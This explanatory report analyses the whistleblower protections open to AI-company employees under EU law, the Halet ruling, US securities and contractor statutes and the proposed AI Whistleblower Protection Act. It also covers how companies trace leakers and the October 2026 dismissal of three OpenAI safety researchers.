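The internal channel is still the best one in principle. But Voorhoof reports that the judges accepted disclosure to the media where the internal channel is unreliable, where the whistleblower is likely to face retaliation, or where the information concerns the employer's core activity. The last condition applied to Halet. The tax arrangements were legal and PwC made money from them, so he had no realistic prospect of persuading his managers to stop. The judges concluded that he could realistically raise the alarm only through the media.

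The Halet judgment could help an AI employee whose concern the Directive doesn't cover. The judges held that the public interest can justify revealing conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", although such conduct carries less weight than unlawful conduct. An employee might argue that releasing a barely tested model is reprehensible even if no rule forbids it. The employee might also argue that an internal complaint won't change the minds of managers who chose a fast launch as a business strategy. This second argument is weaker than it was for Halet, because AI companies say they want to hear safety concerns, whereas PwC presumably didn't want its staff to object to tax planning.

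The government of Luxembourg also read the Directive narrowly. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it argued that whistleblowers may go public only after other channels have failed, and only in the situations the Directive lists. Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a French support organisation, replied that whistleblowing usually needs media coverage to work. The Court held that media coverage is necessary in certain circumstances. Luxembourg lost under the Convention rather than the Directive, so a national court may still accept its reading of Article 15.

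Halet's victory is encouraging for whistleblowers in principle, but hard to rely on when deciding whether to leak. A court weighs the criteria only after the leak, and the judges who heard his case disagreed about the result. Four of the five dissenters thought the Luxembourg courts had balanced the interests acceptably, and the fifth objected to the wider definition of the public interest. The final judgment came about a decade after the leaks began. Article 15 covers fewer subjects but is more predictable, because someone who meets its conditions doesn't also have to show that the public gained more than the company lost.

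### A colleague in Paris

Suppose the evaluator has a colleague in the company's Paris office who learns at work about the five-day biological tests. The colleague qualifies under the Directive even if the decision was made in California and the Paris office is a separate company, since people can report on other organisations they deal with through their work. A contractor in the same position would also qualify.

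The shortened tests may not infringe the AI Act yet, because the Act excludes testing done before a model reaches the market. But the company plans to launch in nine days. If it launches in the EU without properly assessing the risks, it may breach its duty to assess them, and the colleague can report a breach that is very likely to occur. Unlike the evaluator under SB 53, the colleague can treat the poor testing as the breach and doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

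The company could reply that five days of testing is enough. The colleague would then need a reason to think otherwise, such as an experiment that can't be finished in that time. The company could also launch in the United States first and delay the European release, which would leave the colleague with no imminent breach to report. French law might help in that case, because member states may extend protection beyond breaches of EU law, and France's whistleblower statute also covers threats to the general interest.

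The colleague could write to the AI Office today. Seven working days is at least nine calendar days, so the Office could keep its promise and still not acknowledge the report until launch day. It might then take another week or more to say whether it can handle the case. The timetable doesn't require officials to move faster, though an urgent report that gives the launch date might persuade them to.

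A call to a journalist before the launch would have to meet the second or third condition of Article 15, because the first would mean waiting three months. If early tests show that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the second condition fits well, because a release could do irreversible damage. If the colleague knows only that the tests were short, they can argue that an untested model may be dangerous, but a court might find this too speculative for an emergency. They could also argue under the third condition that the Office is unlikely to act within nine days. That is true, but slowness isn't much like the condition's examples of destroyed evidence and collusion.

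A careful colleague would report to the AI Office first, including the launch date, and go to a journalist only if the Office showed no sign of acting. Article 15 doesn't require this order in an emergency, but following it would help show a court that the colleague had good reason to go public. The colleague should also give the journalist only what the story needs, such as the testing schedule and the reason it is too short.

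If the company then dismissed the colleague, the dispute would be very different from one in California, because the company couldn't rely on the leak as an independent reason for the dismissal. A disclosure that meets the conditions of Article 15 doesn't breach any duty of secrecy. The company would have to show that the disclosure fell outside Article 15 or that it had another good reason to dismiss the colleague.

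### A report to Europe from San Francisco

The evaluator in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool too. AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech both say it is open to people outside the EU, but warn that the Office can't protect American workers from retaliation. The Office has jurisdiction over the company because the company sells the model in Europe, but the evaluator's job is in California.

According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive covers someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. An employee of the Paris office temporarily posted to San Francisco might therefore keep its protection while the evaluator at the next desk has none.

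California law may not protect an evaluator who reports to the AI Office either. The office isn't one of SB 53's permitted recipients, and it is uncertain whether a European body counts as a government agency under the state's general whistleblower statute. The company could try to enforce the evaluator's nondisclosure agreement. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but probably not to European ones.

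AIWI suggests a way round this through the SEC. If the evaluator's information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, the evaluator may qualify for the SEC's whistleblower programme, and writing to the AI Office as well doesn't automatically forfeit that protection. But the evaluator would need to follow the SEC's own procedure, because a report to the AI Office doesn't create any protection under US law. The evaluator may also not qualify, since an unsafe testing schedule isn't necessarily a deception of investors.

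American insiders might still want to write to the AI Office, which has specialist staff and power over the company's European business. Ganz and Koch think some will if the United States has no expert office of its own. The evaluator's safest course would be to send a protected report to California's Attorney General first and then write to the AI Office anonymously, without attaching confidential documents. If the company identified and dismissed the evaluator, it could still argue that the European report was the reason. Alternatively, the evaluator could let the colleague in Paris make that report with legal protection. Telling the colleague would carry some risk for the evaluator, but colleagues have ordinary reasons to discuss a test, and the message wouldn't have to leave the company.

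## What US federal law protects and what Congress has proposed

AI employees in the United States can use several federal whistleblower laws, but Congress wrote none of them for AI. Most require the employee to report a safety concern as some other kind of wrongdoing, usually the deception of investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let people report a serious danger directly, but Congress hadn't passed it by the start of December 2026. Neither the existing laws nor the bill would normally protect an insider who warns a journalist about a dangerous model.

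### What the SEC offers

The SEC runs the best-known federal whistleblower programme. Under Dodd-Frank, it pays people who volunteer original information 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. An insider can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. The programme also covers private companies, which can break securities law by lying to people who buy their shares.

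A whistleblower who talks to a reporter can still qualify for an award. Information that comes only from the news doesn't normally count as original, but Congress made an exception for whistleblowers who were the source of the story. An insider who received an award could still have no claim if the company fired them for the leak.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the SEC can act against a contract that breaks this rule even if the contract didn't stop anyone from reporting. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any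 whistleblower award. But the rule doesn't stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who talks to a newspaper.

All of this depends on a securities violation. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon would need reason to believe that the company misled investors about it, and that a reasonable investor would have cared. That belief is easier to justify if the company has told investors that it tests every model thoroughly than if it has said nothing about testing. The SEC has already brought cases over "AI washing", and Legal 500 describes settled charges against two investment advisers that claimed to use AI when they didn't. A company that hides a dangerous capability instead understates what its model can do. This can still be fraud, but the insider's lawyer would have fewer precedents to cite.

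Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect staff at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law covers reports to a supervisor as well as to the authorities. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects people who work for a public company's contractors, so it might help an outside evaluator whom SB 53 leaves out. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau and colleagues, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, a gap Congress closed in 2010.

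### Two rulings on the wrong recipient

Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, said the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He hadn't told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he had no claim under Dodd-Frank, because that law defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

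The order of reports therefore matters. An employee who writes to the SEC and then tells a manager has Dodd-Frank protection, even if the company fires them for what they told the manager. If they tell the manager first, the company can fire them before that protection begins. Sarbanes-Oxley may still cover them at a public company, but they have only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and they can recover only their lost pay, not double that amount as under Dodd-Frank. A newspaper story doesn't count as a report to the SEC, even if SEC staff read it.

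The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled directly on disclosures to newspapers in Tides v. Boeing (2011). Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited computer controls at Boeing and had complained to managers about how the company ran the audits. Both then gave information to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer. Boeing fired them for breaking its rules on disclosures to the press, and they sued under Sarbanes-Oxley.

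Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, to Congress, and to supervisors or others in the company who can deal with the misconduct. The two auditors argued that a newspaper story can cause information to reach an agency or Congress. The judges disagreed because Congress had listed the permitted recipients and left out the media. Federal trial courts in California must follow this ruling. An insider at a public AI company who leaks evidence of investor fraud to a newspaper would have no Sarbanes-Oxley claim for the leak. An insider who was fired could still have a claim based on an earlier complaint to a manager, but would need to show that the complaint contributed to the firing.

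Federal law gives private employees one narrow protection for talking to the press. The National Labor Relations Act protects non-supervisory staff who act together over their working conditions, which can include talking to a reporter. It might cover a group of engineers who complain publicly about a gag clause in their contracts, but probably not a warning that a model endangers the public.

### AI companies as government contractors

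The laws for government contractors may be more useful to safety staff than securities law. Employees of companies with federal contracts can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without showing that anyone broke a law. One statute covers defence contractors and another covers most of the rest. Both let people report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, officials who oversee the contract, or someone in the company whose job is to investigate misconduct, but neither lists journalists.

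These laws may already cover some frontier AI staff, because the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. But special agreements for developing prototypes may not count as contracts under these laws, and a court might protect only reports of dangers connected with the government's business. An insider would need a lawyer to check both points before relying on this protection.

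Legal 500 also mentions the False Claims Act, which lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A company that lied about its safety tests to win a federal contract might be liable. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to join the case, so this route suits an insider who can wait and doesn't need publicity.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

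Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill follows a series of whistleblower laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and doesn't limit protection to people with safety jobs. The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays the person for work, so it would cover a hospital or bank that uses AI.

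The bill would protect three kinds of report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

A reasonable belief is enough, and there is no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike in SB 53.

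Federal courts already assess whether a danger is "substantial and specific" by looking at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, following Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2010). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The government fired her, and the board that hears such cases ordered her reinstatement in 2011. An AI employee wouldn't need to predict a catastrophe to meet this standard, but would need more than a general fear of advanced AI. Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably won't protect reports of "highly speculative future harms".

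Chambers could win after speaking to a newspaper because the law for federal employees doesn't limit most disclosures to a list of recipients. S. 1792 would give AI employees the same kind of danger test, but it lists who can receive their reports: a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill doesn't mention the press, and Bullock and Arnold think it probably won't protect leaks to the media. The Tides ruling supports them, since the judges treated a very similar list as complete.

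Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who sponsored the bill with others, complained that tech companies know far more about their products' dangers than "regulators, independent researchers, and the public", according to his office (2025). But the bill would protect insiders only when they tell regulators. It also creates no office to receive reports, although LawAI recommends one. Insiders would have to decide which agency was responsible for a dangerous model, which may not be obvious.

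An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53.

Under the bill, whistleblowers must file a complaint before they can sue. The bill adopts the complaint procedure for airline employees, which allows only 90 days to file. The Labor Department already applies a 90-day limit under a money-laundering law with a similar structure. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose the claim. Legal 500 says the bill gives whistleblowers six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit.

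An employee who won a retaliation case under the bill would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force the employee into arbitration before they file a complaint. This protection against arbitration is stronger than Dodd-Frank's, since two federal appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration. The bill doesn't offer whistleblowers financial awards like the SEC's.

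| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Contractor laws | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Certain frauds; breaches of SEC rules | Possible securities violations | Contract abuses; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | AI security lapses; federal violations involving AI; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
| Main recipients | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | The SEC | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, company investigators | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
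| Protects leaks to the press | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Deadline for a retaliation claim | 180 days | Up to six years | Three years | Probably 90 days for the first complaint |
| Back pay | Single | Double | Single | Double |

S. 1792 doesn't change trade secrets law, so the federal immunity still wouldn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If an insider gave Congress secret test results about such a danger, the company might sue over the documents and argue that handing them over wasn't a lawful act.

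### The defence-bill amendment and the House draft

Grassley and Coons also tried to attach the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their proposal as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table". This means that senators had not rejected it and could take it up later.

Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment nearly identical to S. 1792, but say it improves on the bill by covering contractors as well as employees. S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The amendment may cover more contract workers, such as people employed by a contractor, but the difference is probably small.

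The Great American AI Act is a much broader House proposal, covering subjects from research funding to safety rules for the largest models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say it includes whistleblower protections, but they consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills for different committees, but doesn't say which bill now contains the whistleblower rules.

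### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 but think one phrase could undermine its main protection. To be protected, an insider must report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just the danger itself. No other federal whistleblower law uses this wording, and a company could claim that any response, however superficial, was appropriate. The insider needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which should make this defence harder to win. But the company knows more than the insider about what its executives considered, so deleting the phrase would be safer.

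The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law, even though states have passed most of the specific AI safety rules. An engineer who reported only that the company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. Gitau and colleagues would extend coverage to violations of state AI laws, and protect people who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague make a report.

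Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting outside evaluators, which is a harder problem. Testing organisations often examine a developer's model under an unpaid agreement. The evaluators work for the testing organisation, so the developer isn't their employer under S. 1792. If an evaluator told Congress about the developer's model, the bill would seem to stop the testing organisation from firing them. It wouldn't stop the developer from ending the organisation's access to its models, which might put the evaluator's job at risk anyway. The proposal would extend the ban on retaliation to companies that control an evaluator's work through a written agreement.

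Gitau and colleagues also argue that double back pay may not be enough for staff who earn much of their income in shares, because courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts. Pay data for Anthropic engineers suggest that the median engineer would earn about $240,000 to $312,000 a year without equity and $557,000 with it. If back pay excluded equity, doubling it would only roughly restore the engineer's ordinary pay and wouldn't make up for a rise in the value of the shares. Gitau and colleagues want the definition of back pay to include equity explicitly.

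Visa holders have a more urgent problem, since they may have to leave the country before they win in court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending. The proposal would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, and let officials seek a court order to keep the person in their job. The bill may already include part of this proposal, because the airline procedure it adopts lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement after an investigation.

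S. 1792 would make a company pay the person it harmed but would not fine the company. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine per violation would be $5 million, compared with the $10,000 that California's Labor Commissioner can impose. Gitau and colleagues would also ban contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC does.

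Their boldest proposal is to protect insiders who go public, including to the press, if a report has failed, if there is an imminent and serious danger, or if official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. These conditions resemble the EU's but are more generous in two ways. A failed internal report would be enough, without a separate report to an authority, and the danger wouldn't have to involve a breach of the law. Ganz and Koch are among the writers who recommend this protection for S. 1792, but they don't recommend it in their general guide for legislators.

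Some of the bill's supporters would not welcome protection for disclosures to the press. Bullock and Arnold, who worry about trade secrets, call it sensible to protect only reports to officials or inside the company. Protecting disclosures to the press would also make the bill harder to pass, because senators who support protecting reports to Congress may not want to extend that protection to reports to journalists.

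### Who objects

Opponents have said little in public. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold found no substantial pushback from industry, perhaps because a company can comply with the bill simply by not punishing whistleblowers. The criticisms that business groups made of SB 53 would also apply to this bill, especially the complaint that a test based on danger is subjective. Opponents could also object to the bill's breadth. Its supporters talk mostly about frontier AI insiders, but it would cover almost any American worker who reports that an employer broke federal law while using AI.

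Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure avoids a long debate, but a single senator can block it. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending and didn't name anyone who had objected. In May, the Senate had used the same procedure to pass a narrower whistleblower bill, S. 4631, which protects defence contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee (Congressional Record, 2026). Senators are evidently willing to pass some whistleblower protections without a debate, so the obstacle is probably something about the AI bill or the timing.

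### What happens in January

Congress still hadn't finished the defence bill at the start of December 2026. Senators voted on 14 July not to begin debating their version, and the House passed its own on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating provisions on chip exports for the final bill. It isn't clear whether the final bill will include the whistleblower amendment.

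If it isn't, and Congress doesn't pass S. 1792 separately, the proposals will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill, which would go back to committee. They could use the same text or fix the problems Gitau and colleagues identified.

Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but Coons will be in the majority. The bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes, and President Trump could veto it. So its supporters have good reason to keep it bipartisan, even if that means leaving out large fines and protection for leaks.

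### How federal law could remove state protections

Congress could also reduce insiders' existing protections by pre-empting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Several proposals would replace the states' different AI rules with national ones. The Senate removed an early version from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

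The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. It would not override rules on how people use AI or general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

SB 53's whistleblower rules might be lost along with the rest of the law, because they apply only to frontier developers. California could argue that the rules regulate employment rather than model development. If that argument failed, a safety researcher would lose the state's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. The researcher might also lose access to the anonymous internal reporting process and its monthly updates.

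California's general whistleblower statute would probably survive because it covers every industry, but it might become less useful. If Congress cancelled SB 53's safety duties, an employee who reported that a company had broken its safety framework might no longer be reporting a violation of law.

The effect depends on what Congress puts in their place. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require companies to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent checks. An employee could report a breach of these federal duties under California's general statute, and under S. 1792 if it passed. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with strong pre-emption but without S. 1792, safety researchers in California could still report broken rules but might lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

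Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. SB 53's whistleblower rules would have a better chance of surviving under that version. Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to the changes. He also co-sponsors the House version of S. 1792, so he may want to pair pre-emption with federal whistleblower protection.

### The evaluator and federal law

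Federal law today gives the San Francisco evaluator little protection unless the company has misled someone. If the company told investors that it always runs six weeks of biological testing, the evaluator could write to the SEC, and should do so before telling a manager. If it only promised to test its models, five days of testing probably isn't investor fraud.

The company might also have misled the government. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the company took part and told officials that the six-week tests were complete, it may have committed a crime, since federal law forbids material false statements to federal agencies. The evaluator could report this possible crime under California's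 general statute. If the company has a federal contract, the evaluator could also try reporting the danger to an inspector general under the contractor laws.

S. 1792 would make the evaluator's decision easier. It would clearly protect a report to any member of Congress, which SB 53 may not do, and the evaluator wouldn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people might be killed or hurt. If early tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a decision to launch after five days would look like a failure to respond appropriately. If the tests were too short to show anything, the evaluator would have much the same difficulty as under SB 53, although the severity of the possible harm and the nine-day deadline would help.

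A report to Congress could also bring publicity without a leak. A member who took the evaluator's warning seriously could describe it at a hearing or on the floor, where the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say. The evaluator would lose control over the timing and the details, and the member might do nothing before the launch. But under S. 1792 the company couldn't lawfully fire the evaluator for telling the member, though it probably could for telling a reporter the same thing.

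## Which channel better protects the person who speaks

An insider can be safe because the company never learns who spoke, or because the law provides a remedy if the company finds out and retaliates. A press source usually has only the first kind of safety, while someone who makes a protected disclosure to an authority may have both. An outside authority is therefore probably the safer choice for anyone a statute covers. An internal report can carry the same legal protection, but it gives the company text it could use to identify the author.

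### How a company narrows down a source

A company looking for a source can start with its own records rather than the journalist. It lists everyone who had access to each published fact and looks for people on every list. Suppose a story quotes a schedule that 60 employees could open, a message from a channel with 25 members, and a remark from a meeting of 12. Perhaps only three people had access to all of it. Investigators can then check which of the three opened the schedule shortly before the story ran.

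OpenAI has reportedly automated part of this work. In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give it a news article, and it searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It suggests which files or channels contained the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

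The method can also point to the wrong person. A source may have heard about a document from a colleague who had access to it, or two sources may each have supplied half the story, and the one employee who had access to all of it is innocent. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company could still dismiss someone on a suspicion that wouldn't convince a court.

Companies can also mark documents in advance. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps are enough to give each of 1,024 people a different version. A source who forwards the exact text of a marked email can be identified from it.

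A careful reporter can protect a source by paraphrasing documents, leaving out details that few people knew and finding a second source. But reporters normally ask the company for comment before publishing, and the company may learn from the questions how much the reporter knows. The source's earlier complaints are harder to hide. Most insiders complain to a manager before they call a journalist, so when the story appears the company may already have a short list of people who objected.

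### What a journalist's promise is worth

California's shield law, which is part of the state constitution, gives journalists strong protection for their sources. A court can't hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. Courts normally use contempt, which can mean jail, to force a reluctant witness to answer.

After someone leaked plans for an unreleased Apple product to several websites in 2004, Apple tried to obtain one site's emails from its email provider. In O'Grady v. Superior Court (2006), a state appeals court held that the shield law covered the websites as well as traditional newspapers. It blocked Apple's attempt partly because the company hadn't exhausted other ways of finding the leaker. That reasoning helps journalists but is less reassuring for staff, because it encourages a company to investigate its own employees first.

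Congress has never passed a federal shield law. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment doesn't let reporters refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about their sources. Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to answer. Many federal courts, including those in California, recognise a limited privilege in civil cases, but a judge can override it if a company badly needs the name and can't get it elsewhere. A company that sues an unknown leaker under federal trade secrets law therefore has a better chance of forcing the reporter to name the source than one that sues in a state court.

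A journalist who breaks a promise of confidentiality may have to pay damages. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers overruled their reporters and named Dan Cohen, a political consultant who had given the reporters information in confidence. He lost his job the same day. The Supreme Court held in Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991) that the First Amendment didn't bar his claim, and he eventually recovered $200,000. The ruling would help an AI insider whose name an editor decided to print, but probably not one whose company identified them from details in the story.

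### How well officials and hotlines keep names

Nobody publishes figures on how often officials or hotlines reveal the identities of people who write to them. Whistleblower laws impose different duties of confidentiality, but mistakes happen even at experienced agencies. In 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer investigating a trading firm called Pipeline had shown a whistleblower's notebook to one of the firm's executives, who recognised the handwriting.

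The content of a typed report can also identify its author. A useful report has to be specific, and each detail reduces the number of people who could have written it. The same is true of a newspaper story, but everyone at the company can read the story, while the company may never see the wording of a report to an authority. A careful official can also hide what prompted an inquiry by asking for the test records of several models instead of one. So a confidential report usually gives a company's investigators fewer clues about its source than an article does.

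But the official eventually has to question the company, and a narrow question can reveal almost as much as the report. Meta's alleged firing of two of the employees who had spoken anonymously to a Senate subcommittee suggests that this risk is real. If Meta did fire them, it must have identified them or thought it had.

Internal hotlines carry more risk because the company has the report from the start. If only eight people worked on a test, one of those eight probably wrote any anonymous message about it, and their managers may recognise the writing style. OpenAI's leak-hunting tool could presumably compare a hotline report with internal messages as easily as it compares a news article, although nothing public suggests anyone has used it that way.

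In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone he had helped to hire. The team didn't find the author, but British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for the attempt. California's regulators would have a weaker basis for such a fine, since SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid trying to identify an anonymous critic.

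### Why retaliation cases are slow and hard to win

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after telling a supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he didn't have to prove it, but in 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions were flawed.

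Murray's case was unusually long, but most causes of delay are common. An employee may have to complain to an agency before suing, then spend months getting documents from the company. If the company loses, it can appeal. Many employees settle, often on confidential terms, so it is hard for outsiders to know how often whistleblowers succeed.

Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on why managers acted, and the managers control most of the evidence. Few will write that they fired someone for raising a safety concern. They can usually find another reason, because almost everyone breaks a minor rule at some point, and a long investigation of one employee's messages is likely to find a violation. A dismissal soon after the report helps the employee's case, but the timing can be a coincidence, since a company under pressure may also be investigating leaks and cutting staff in the same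 months.

Retaliation is easier to prove under laws like SB 53, which require the employee to show only that the complaint was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The employee can win even if the company also had other reasons. These laws don't help much when the retaliation is subtle. If a researcher gets less computing power for experiments after a complaint, the company can say that other projects mattered more, and that will often be true.

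Winning a legal case doesn't necessarily repair a career either. Lukasz Krupski, the Tesla whistleblower in AIWI's collection, won both of his cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, according to AIWI, but he remains unemployed. Other employers may avoid a known whistleblower. Staying unidentified would prevent this and a retaliation claim against the old employer would not, which is the best argument for preferring secrecy to a legal remedy.

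A press source whom the company identifies may also become a defendant. The company can sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement and, if the material was a trade secret, for damages that a federal court can double in the worst cases. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime with a sentence of up to ten years. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected violations to officials or attorneys. The immunity applies to both state and federal trade secrets claims and covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, so an employee could be sued for emailing a newspaper the same test results that could safely go in a lawyer's letter to the Attorney General.

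### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak to the press. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI then began investigating the leak.

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had argued inside the company against designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face and had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help.

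*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that in September OpenAI's security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. California law generally forbids employers to ask for personal messages, except in investigations of misconduct. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

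The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Hindustan Times and The Indian Express (2026) report what each of them says they heard instead:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
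| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

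On 8 October they published a letter warning OpenAI's board and its safety committees that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on working with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni and Korbak went further in their own posts, saying they believed OpenAI had fired them over their safety work.

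OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. They said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, praised the researchers' work and agreed that the industry must keep its models monitorable. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," they wrote. A spokeswoman later added that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company didn't object to Wang's access to the executive's inbox, which makes her dismissal harder to understand.

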